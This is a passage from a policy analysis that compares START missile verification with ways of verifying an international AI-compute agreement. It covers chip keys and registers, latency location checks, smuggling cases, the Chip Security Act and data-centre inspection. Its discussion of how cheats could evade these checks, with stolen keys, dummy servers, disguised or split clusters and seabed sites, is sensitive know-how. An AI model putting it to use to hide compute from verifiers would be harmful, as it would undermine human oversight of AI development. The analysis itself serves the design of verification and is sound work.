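Scher and Thiergart suggest having a small group of experts from each country check chip designs under strict security. Baker points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their missile bases. These examples are encouraging, but the governments were deciding about security risks that they understood. TSMC and its customers would be risking their own commercial advantage, and would probably want compensation or strong guarantees before agreeing.

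### Chinese production

An arrangement covering only TSMC and the main HBM makers would miss most of the chips China makes for itself. Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips a quarter in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter, Huawei's chips made up about 7 percent of all the chips in Epoch's estimates, but only 3 percent of the total computing power.

The Chinese figures are also among the least certain. Epoch AI gets Huawei's volumes from other analysts and warns against reading its Huawei ranges too literally. It has firmer evidence for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, whose annual report gives the number of units it produced and sold.

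The draft treaty would deal with this by making China a founding member and halting production at any plant that monitors could not cover. In one respect, China's plants would suit START's methods better than TSMC's would, because China would both host the monitors and be bound by the limit. Monitors could live outside the fence, as they did at Votkinsk, and China could have the right to station its own monitors at American plants.

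But China would have a reason to refuse that did not apply to the Soviet Union. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Monitors who learned which machines a Chinese plant used, and how well they worked, could help Washington tighten those restrictions. China might therefore insist that the United States relax its export controls before any monitors arrived, while the United States might refuse to do so until the monitors were in place.

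## Identifying and locating AI chips after sale

Monitors at the packaging plants could establish how many AI chips exist, but each chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and several owners in different countries. START tracked missiles after they left the factory through serial numbers and reports of each move. The United States already has a reason to want similar tracking for chips, because it restricts exports of advanced ones to China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who said that American officials had no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export.

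Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies that wanted to be certain where their chips went used to send employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. That would be hard to do for ten million chips a year, so most proposals rely on an identity that each chip carries.

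### From a printed label to a secret key

The simplest way to identify a chip is by a serial number printed on the chip, the server or the box. Such a number resembles START's numbers but is easier to move from one object to another. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a case in which workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a fake company, before export.

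A manufacturer can also write a number into the silicon by permanently altering tiny fuses during production. Nobody can peel this number off, but an inspector has to read it through software, and a smuggler could program an ordinary computer to report the same number.

A secret key solves this problem because the chip can prove that it holds the key without disclosing it:

1. The maker stores a private key inside the chip and puts a matching public key in a register.
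2. A verifier sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip combines the number with its private key and returns the result, called a signature.
4. The verifier uses the public key to check that only this chip's private key could have produced the signature.

Someone who records the exchange cannot reuse it, because the next random number will be different. Fetter and Garwin described an early version of this scheme in 1989. Their electronic tag would have held a list of secret numbers and erased each one after giving it out, while the verifier kept a master list for comparison. With public keys, the verifier needs no secret list, so a thief who stole the register could not forge any chip's replies.

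| Identity | Copying | Removal | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| START's serial number | Easy | Hard to move unnoticed, but the owner could change a canister's contents | The missile's owner |
| Printed label on a chip or server | Easy | Easy | The maker and everyone who has handled the item |
| Number fused into the silicon | Easy to imitate in software | Very hard | The maker and whoever controls the software |
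| Secret key | Hard unless someone extracts the key | Very hard | The maker, which might keep a copy of the key |

Scher and Thiergart identify protecting a chip's key as the main security problem in locating chips remotely, because anyone who extracted the key could answer in the chip's place from somewhere else. They discuss enclosures that would destroy a chip if someone tampered with it. If every chip has a different key, a smuggler has to extract each one separately, unless a design flaw exposes all the keys at once.

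Under START, the missile's owner issued its identifying number. A chip's identity is set by its maker, which is usually a different company from the buyer, so a buyer who wants to hide a chip does not control its identity. This is an improvement for export controls, but it would help less in a treaty between the United States and China. China would have to trust keys installed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust keys installed by Huawei. For missile tags, Fetter and Garwin suggested supplying twice as many as needed, so that the other side could choose half at random and take them apart. Experts could also take apart a few randomly chosen chips to look for hidden circuits, but they could not prove that the maker had kept no copies of the keys.

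Inspectors would also need to know which chips are in which server. An AI server commonly holds eight chips, and a technician can replace them. A chip register could pair each server's number with the keys of the chips inside, much as START paired canisters with missiles. An inspector could check the pairing at any time by switching the server on.

### A register of transfers

No international chip register exists, but one would work in basically the same way as START's system of notices. Suppose a chip numbered 5530 leaves a packaging plant for a data centre in Malaysia.

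| Event | Who reports it | What goes into the register |
|---|---|---|
| Chip leaves the plant | Packaging company | Number, model, public key, destination |
| Technicians fit it into a server | Server maker | Link between the chip and the server |
| Server is about to ship | Seller | Buyer, declared site, expected arrival |
| Server arrives and starts up | Buyer | Confirmation and the chip's first signed reply |
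| Owner sells the server | Old and new owners | New owner and site |
| Chip fails and goes for repair | Owner and repair company | New location, and the number of any replacement |
| Owner scraps the chip | Owner and an inspector | Proof of destruction |

The seller should stay responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms its arrival. If a distributor reports sending 1,000 chips and the buyer confirms 990, someone has to account for the other ten. Under START, the same government reported both a missile's departure and its arrival, so it could make the two reports match. Faking matching reports for a chip sale would normally require two companies in two countries to collude.

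In the largest case so far, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that an executive and a manager at an American server maker worked with a Southeast Asian buyer to prepare false documents naming that buyer as the final user of servers that went to China. A register built only from the two companies' paperwork would have recorded these transfers as complete, so a register also needs evidence from the chips.

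Resale is also a problem because the original exporter may lose track of a chip after two or three owners. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often it changes hands. That body could be the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, or the chip designers, or a trusted third party.

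Owners may not want a foreign government to see the whole register. Fetter and Garwin proposed an encrypted list that would reveal only the yes-or-no answer to a question such as whether tank 1197 was allowed in zone 11. An inspector in Malaysia could likewise check whether chip 5530 was allowed there without learning where the owner kept its other chips.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

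A signed reply proves which key produced it. The time it takes can also limit where the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. In ordinary optical fibre, light covers only about 200. The question and the reply each have to make the journey, so:

**maximum distance = signal speed × time from question to reply ÷ 2**

| Time from question to reply | Maximum distance at full light speed | Maximum distance through ordinary fibre |
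|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | 400 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Verifiers would put trusted computers, called landmark servers, at known places. If one in Singapore gets a valid reply from chip 5530 in four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in China, because China's Hainan island is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Verifiers who suspect a determined cheat should use the light-speed column, because a radio link can carry signals faster than ordinary fibre.

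Network detours, congestion and the chip's own computing time all slow the reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. At light speed, two milliseconds of computing time would add 300 kilometres to the maximum distance. Verifiers can repeat the question and keep the fastest reply. A slow reply alone does not establish the chip's location, since the chip may be in China or behind a busy network connection in Kuala Lumpur.

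*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that this method is much less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake. It concluded that a software-only version was feasible and relatively cheap for chips in the near future. For older hardware, Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor beside the chip.

A smuggler could try putting a relay beside the landmark server. The relay would still have to send each question to the real chip and wait for a signature, so it could not shorten the delay. Fetter and Garwin worried about a similar trick with missile tags, in which a counterfeit tag relayed the reader's signal to a genuine tag elsewhere.

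A stolen key would defeat the check. The smuggler could load it into a cheap computer in Singapore, which would reply promptly while the chip ran in China. Only someone who visited the site would find a small computer where an AI chip should be.

The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so even a reply within one millisecond would not quite rule out a site on the Chinese side. Since the result is a circle on the map, verifiers cannot use it to determine which building the chip is in or who owns it. If an owner in Singapore sold a chip to an undeclared company across the strait in Malaysia, the replies would look much the same.

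### When a chip does not reply

A smuggler without the key can keep the chip off the internet. Verifiers would then see only that it had stopped replying, which also happens when a chip fails, loses power or goes into storage.

A chip agreement could use presumptions and time limits, as START did with canisters and missiles in transit. It could set one deadline for new chips to come online and another for unresponsive chips to reply. If a chip missed its deadline, the owner would have to show it to an inspector, and it would count against the owner's limit until then. Some military and research computers are deliberately kept off the internet, so they would need inspections from the start.

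CSET concludes that location checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but not trivial cost. It also warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining signal checks with physical inspections. Inspections are useful because when a chip does not respond to a signal check, someone has to go and find out why.

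### Missing chips and surplus chips

START's inspectors looked mainly for surplus missiles, because a country that declared more than it had only hurt itself. Chip inspectors also have to look for missing items. A surplus chip is one that inspectors find but cannot match to the register, perhaps because it came from a secret production line. As with an untagged missile, finding one is enough to prove a violation. A missing chip is in the register but not at its declared site, and someone else may now be using it. Missing chips are the main concern in export control, where a buyer gains by claiming to still hold chips that are already gone.

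Signal checks can reveal only missing chips, because verifiers have no key for a chip that was never registered. They have to find unregistered chips in person.

Because the danger is that chips go missing, a cheat can also use dummy servers to hide a sale. Dummy missile launchers would not have lowered the count under START. In the case already mentioned, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working copies where the Southeast Asian buyer was supposed to be storing its servers. The server maker's own auditors saw some of them in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker allegedly using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes.

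These are allegations, and the Justice Department stressed in its March 2026 announcement that the defendants are presumed innocent. The method would have fooled any inspector who only compared stickers with a list, but not one who powered on a few servers and requested signed replies from their chips.

### How much smuggling there is

CSET calls it indisputable that companies are diverting AI chips to China and other forbidden destinations, but says nobody knows the exact volume. The buyer in the server case allegedly bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. AI Frontiers cites press reports of a Shenzhen vendor arranging a shipment worth over $100 million, and of more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reaching Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

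The Russian deal implies a price of about $37,500 per chip. At that price, $510 million would buy around 13,600 chips, more than the 10,000 that Baker takes as the lower bound for a serious violation of an AI treaty. This conversion is rough because a server's value includes more than its chips, but it suggests that a single smuggling network could move enough chips for such a violation in a few weeks.

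Prosecutions don't show the total amount of smuggling, since they cover only the schemes that investigators discovered. BIS has few people for this work. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the agency's resources extremely constrained and says that stopping smuggling has proved almost impossible. Investigators have hidden location trackers in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker can reveal where one delivery went, but it follows the packaging or the server rather than the chips, and it is no use once somebody finds it.

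### Checking a sample of a large fleet

Inspectors could not visit every chip, but the sampling formula used for START's serial numbers works well for chips. If one percent of a large fleet is missing and inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random from the register, they have about a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one missing chip.

| Chips in the fleet | Chips missing | Chance of finding at least one missing chip |
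|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 97.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 95.3% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 95.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 95.1% |

The sample hardly needs to grow with the fleet because each choice has about a one percent chance of landing on a missing chip, whether the fleet has ten thousand chips or ten million. The chance that none of the 300 choices lands on a missing chip is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. Detection is slightly more likely in the fleet of 1,000 because the sample is a large share of it.

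The number of random checks needed depends on the share of chips that is missing. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need roughly three divided by that share. If 1,000 chips are missing from ten million, they need about 30,000 checks. The 13,600 chips in the example above would be only 0.14 percent of a year's world production, so a random sample of 300 from that production would have about a one in three chance of including one of them. The same 300 checks at the suspected buyer's warehouse would almost certainly have exposed the scheme, provided the inspectors tested the chips themselves rather than relying on the stickers. Random sampling is therefore a good general safeguard, but leads about particular buyers are far more useful.

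Inspecting chips chosen individually from the register can also require a lot of travel, because 300 chips may be in 200 buildings. Signal checks reduce this travel because verifiers can query every connected chip remotely, then send inspectors to a sample of those that do not respond.

Ordinary failures make the results harder to interpret. If two percent of chips are offline for ordinary reasons, a sample of 300 will contain about six that don't respond. If smugglers have taken another one percent, it will contain about nine. Even with no smuggling, nine or more chips in the sample would fail to respond about 15 percent of the time, so verifiers could not accuse an owner based on this number alone. They would have to trace each chip that didn't respond. Fetter and Garwin warned that frequent false alarms could hide cheating, and that a country might even cause them deliberately before breaking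 the rules.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of tracking compulsory for American AI chips sold abroad. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill would require a "chip security mechanism" before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The bill leaves the choice of mechanism open. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, and signal checks through a trusted landmark server. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported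 that the effort had gained urgency a week earlier, when a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted over the dummy servers.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. START's inspectors, by contrast, named a site only after they had landed. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but the dummy servers support Rehman's objection. Rehman also criticises the bill's deadline, which gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, allows about the same time for putting the more practical methods into use.

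CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, so that officials could compare the results before making one compulsory. The drawback is that companies could use weaker methods until then. CSET ranks signal checks above inventory software and inspections by mail or video.

By July 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip measures that senators planned to add to the annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The other two would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and says that leaders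 expected to publish the combined text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law, though it had not been enacted by 4 December.

The industry's public and private views of the bill seem to differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

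In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Because it is a tool for customers, it is closer to START's declarations than to its inspections, and a customer that had secretly sold its chips would have little reason to use it honestly.

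### Security, privacy and sovereignty

Nvidia says publicly that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, replies that the bill forbids these things. But the text it quotes says only that the law may not be read as requiring a mechanism, such as a kill switch, that hinders the chip's operation, which does not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

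Even a simple location check requires software that responds to outside messages, and attackers might exploit a flaw in it. Fetter and Garwin's partial solution for electronic tags was to let the monitored side supply the communications link. A data centre's owner could likewise relay and record every message. Each exchange needs only a random number sent to the chip and a signature sent back, so anything else would be easy to notice. The owner would gain nothing by delaying a message, because that would only make the chip look farther away.

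Foster wants to go further, with a law requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. This would largely solve the problem of silent chips, since a smuggled chip could not stay silent and keep working normally. But it would also give whoever issued the licences power over other countries' computers, and Nvidia's objection to kill switches would apply much more strongly to it than to a location check.

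The privacy problem is smaller than it was for mobile missiles, which had to stay hidden to survive. A large data centre does not move, and satellites can usually see it. A delay measurement shows only the general area a chip is in. The register is more sensitive, because it would show how many chips each company owned, and an encrypted list could hide only part of that. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that countries' willingness to accept intrusive measures will depend on how much they distrust one another and fear advanced AI.

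Sovereignty is the harder objection. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's opposition to the three American bills in July. Friendly countries may also dislike a foreign government tracking computers they have paid for, and CSIS asks whether such controls will preserve global trust in American technology. START's hosts accepted intrusion partly because they received the same rights in return, which the Chip Security Act does not offer buyers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, but China would hardly regard such a party as neutral. A treaty would need servers that both sides had checked, and each side would need the right to query the other's chips.

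Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little unless we know who is using it. CSET's and IAPS's findings count against the first claim, at least for checks that establish only a general area. The second claim is correct, since a chip in Singapore may be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for a Chinese company that rents it over the internet. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule to limit such remote use through data centres in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. A chip could be used in breach of that rule while staying at its registered location and answering every challenge on time.

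## Inspecting declared data centres and searching for undeclared ones

START confined road-mobile launchers to small declared bases, so an unexplained launcher anywhere else was evidence of cheating. An AI agreement could similarly allow large groups of chips only at declared data centres. Inspectors would have to check those sites and search for undeclared ones.

### Bringing chips into declared sites

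The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would apply this rule to any "covered chip cluster", a group of AI chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips would belong to the same cluster if they were in the same place, if the links between their servers carried more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they worked together over any network. A company could therefore keep two servers of eight H100s each in its office without declaring them, but adding a third would bring all 24 chips under the treaty.

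Members would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and network connections. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they were once they had cameras and other monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger sites. Their owners would still own the chips but use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

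The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters. In the timetable Scher and colleagues attach to the draft, governments register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, but don't register clusters of 16 until the second year.

After that, an owner would need approval to move chips and would have to give at least 14 days' notice. START required only 24 hours' notice before a launcher left for a new base. Inspectors could watch the chips being moved. In an emergency, the owner could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable. The treaty's technical body would check that the move had happened as reported.

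START let launchers scatter so that they could survive an attack, while the draft treaty would concentrate chips. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because other countries could more easily disable the chips if their owner broke the agreement, and the draft allows military action against AI facilities as a last resort. A government that considers its data centres vital to its defence may see this vulnerability as a reason not to sign.

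### From a display to a visit

START's displays worked because a satellite could count launchers standing in the open. Chips are inside servers, so opening a data centre's roof would reveal very little. Inspectors would instead have to visit the site, count the chips in the hall or query the chips directly.

The draft treaty would give inspectors continuous access to declared sites, at least at first. A site with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers has 12,500 servers. An inspector who spent ten seconds on each server could count them all in about 35 hours, then open a sample to compare the chips inside with the register. Scher and Thiergart suggest that security cameras could then show whether anyone removed chips between visits.

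If the chips held secret keys, inspectors could also request signed replies from them, as in the schemes for location verification. The replies would identify each chip, which satellite pictures could not do for launchers, so inspectors would not count a chip twice if it moved between two sites. Inspectors would still have to walk through the halls to find chips that nobody had registered.

A declared data centre could also contain an undeclared cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors check the building's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. START's limit on shelters served a similar purpose by leaving no covered space for an extra launcher.

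The draft treaty allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" of undeclared sites a year in each country. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials from another member could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. But the council led by the United States and China would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness, because each would worry most about the other's secret projects.

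### What outside observers can establish

Observers without access to a site have to work from its surroundings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centres can be found mainly because their chillers are hard to hide. Analysts also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units and their fans, work out how much heat the units can remove, and infer from that how much power the computers use. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

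The method is less accurate elsewhere. Epoch AI calculates that 80 percent of its estimates of computing power consumption should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cooling model alone could be wrong by a factor of two, partly because, as TechSpot reported, a cooling unit's capacity depends on how fast its fans run. Mistaking one type of cooler for another can cause a larger error. Epoch's analysts first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external fans.

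Imagery is most useful for checking an owner's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. In April 2025 the builder reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15. Estimates of the site's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The study found satellite pictures better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or watching finished ones.

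Even an exact power figure would not give the number of chips, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts the whole site at 237 megawatts of power for computing and 199,000 H100-equivalents. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch expects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. An observer who measured exactly 100 megawatts could infer either 84,000 or 229,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which ratio applied. Epoch based its estimate of the chips at Omaha partly on which models were available, and it marks its identification of the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

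On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily secret, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and says it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts. Intelligence agencies have more sources and should be able to find more data centres.

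Ownership records can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from an Epoch dataset that traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would limit the largest possible hidden cluster to roughly a million chips, which is still ten times the size of the 100,000-chip cluster considered below.

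### How much power a hidden cluster needs

A hidden missile is of little use without a launcher and a trained crew, and a new design also needs flight tests. Hidden chips need electricity, cooling and a network. An H100 uses about 700 watts. Epoch AI derives a factor of 1.74 from an Nvidia server design to allow for the rest of the servers and the network, and multiplies the result by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other needs of the building. For 100,000 H100s, this gives:

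**100,000 × 0.7 kW × 1.74 × (1.2 to 1.4) = 146 to 171 megawatts**

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 150 megawatts. The same calculation gives the power for smaller clusters in the table. The training times are from Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their peak speed.

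| H100s in the hidden cluster | Total power | Time to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 146–171 MW | 3 hours | A very large site, hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 15–17 MW | 28 hours | Large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1.5–1.7 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.15–0.17 MW | 117 days | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container |

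Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit of detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A building for that many chips might cover only 2,000 square metres but have a row of cooling towers, which is unusual for a building that size. They cite a test in which software searching satellite pictures found every data centre in its sample above ten megawatts and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to set a firm limit, and other methods might find smaller clusters.

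These results are for data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that observers could not rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government deliberately concealed them. It could put one in an old factory that already had a large power supply, or describe it as a cryptocurrency mine. The United States has at least 137 such mines, some using up to 500 megawatts, and their electricity demand is steady, like that of an AI cluster. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting sites with unusually high consumption, including aluminium smelters.

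Teague and colleagues also considered putting 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Seventy-five to 100 sealed capsules could hold them, and in most coastal waters their heat would be indistinguishable from natural variations in temperature. But underwater microphones might pick up the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and other countries can track those ships. Teague and colleagues judge an underground or disguised site on land much more likely, mainly because technicians could reach the chips.

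That access matters because large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A hidden cluster therefore needs a crew, as a mobile missile does, and any crew member could reveal it.

In other respects, chips are easier to use secretly. A country with illegal missiles had good reason to keep them away from declared bases, but a government with a hidden cluster could let its engineers practise at declared data centres, develop software there within the permitted limits, and carry it to the hidden site on a disk. Nothing in this process is as visible as a missile flight test. After training a model, the government could copy it elsewhere and switch the cluster off, whereas illegal missiles had to stay hidden for as long as the country wanted to be able to use them.

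### Training spread over several small sites

A government could also divide a training run among several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would need seven to nine megawatts apiece, below the level at which the satellite test was reliable. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about this size might together carry out a large run, which is another reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. They base this warning on expected advances in distributed training, not on a demonstration of a covert run.

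The main technical obstacle is communication, because chips that train a model together have to combine their results repeatedly. Suppose each site sends two bytes for each of a model's 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sending these 200 gigabytes takes 64 seconds at 25 gigabits a second. If the sites did this after every ten-second training step, they would spend most of their time waiting. Doing it every 100 steps instead would add only about 6 percent to the training time, though the model might learn less from each step.

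Distance alone therefore does not determine whether two sites are separate clusters. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than ten kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. The draft treaty's definition is better suited to distributed training, because it covers chips that work together at any distance. The treaty would also ban research into training methods that make monitored facilities easier to avoid. But inspectors who found one small cluster would still have to find out what it was connected to.

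Using more sites also gives investigators more chances to find one. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, investigators would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one undeclared cluster, which would be enough to prove a violation. Every site would also need its own power supply and technicians. Splitting a run helps a cheat only if small sites are much harder to find than large ones, and the evidence on cooling equipment suggests they are.

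### Counting chips and checking their use

START mainly verified the number and location of weapons. An inspector who found nine permitted missiles at a base did not have to establish how they had been used. AI chips are harder to verify because the same chips can run an existing model for customers in the morning and train a forbidden one in the afternoon. If an agreement limits training, a data centre could have the permitted chips in the permitted places and still violate it.

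Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting" for this problem. A data centre would record what its chips did, and inspectors would check parts of the record, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. The owner would then try to show that the chips had too few unexplained hours for a forbidden training run.

Under the assumptions in the table, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million H100-hours available in a 30-day month, so the run would use only 0.4 percent of them. To rule out such a run, the owner's records would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of the site's H100-hours, and even then small gaps could add up from one month to the next.

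Physical limits on the network might require less bookkeeping. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the rest of the building. The slow connections could carry text answers to users, but not the data needed to combine results from large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because inspectors would not need to see the owner's software. The limits would become less effective if engineers found ways to train with much less communication.

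The draft treaty would also allow cameras and measurements of power use. If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off while inspectors or approved equipment confirmed that they stayed off. This fallback is reliable, but it would also stop every permitted use.

Checking what an existing model is doing would be harder still. Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult it would be. In August 2025 they assumed that running the models available then would not substantially speed up the development of superintelligence, but that assumption is much weaker for the models of late 2026. If an agreement needed to stop AI systems from doing AI research, inspectors would have to examine the content of the systems' work as well as the amount of computation.

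### What monitoring reveals

Records of chip use contain much more than evidence of compliance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a War on the Rocks analysis, considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. Inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Even summaries might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and better AI tools could later extract more from stored data.

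Daley argues that this can become a cycle. A government afraid of spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stronger checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can make the problem worse, because the tools that detect violations also help uncover secrets.

Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", in which inspectors would collect only what they needed to judge compliance, and the inspected country could check what they had collected and kept. This was fairly easy under START when monitors measured a canister from the outside. Daley acknowledges that no one has proven it can be done for a large data centre when the inspecting government is determined to learn more. The draft treaty would allow different methods at sensitive sites, with more automatic checks and less access for foreign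 inspectors. That might satisfy the military, but human inspection would be weakest at the sites a rival trusted least.

### Whether detection would come in time

American officials judged START partly by whether they could detect a violation early enough to respond. Daley applies a similar test to AI. If inspectors discover a forbidden run after the owner has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

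By this standard, the draft treaty's limit is too low for its inspections to interrupt most hidden runs. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, and the accused country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors after the council approved a visit. If the accusing country first asked for an explanation, the accused country would have five days to respond. Inspectors might catch a cluster of 1,000 chips during its 12-day run, but a cluster that small is much harder to find. Verifiers would therefore have to find the hidden chips before training began.

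A higher limit would give inspectors more time to find an illegal training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that would ban training above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. Reaching 10²⁷ would take 117 days with 100,000 H100s and more than three years with 10,000, so a cheat would have to run a large, conspicuous site for months. But countries could legally train much more capable models, and better training methods would keep increasing what they could achieve below the limit.

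### Suspending inspection in an emergency

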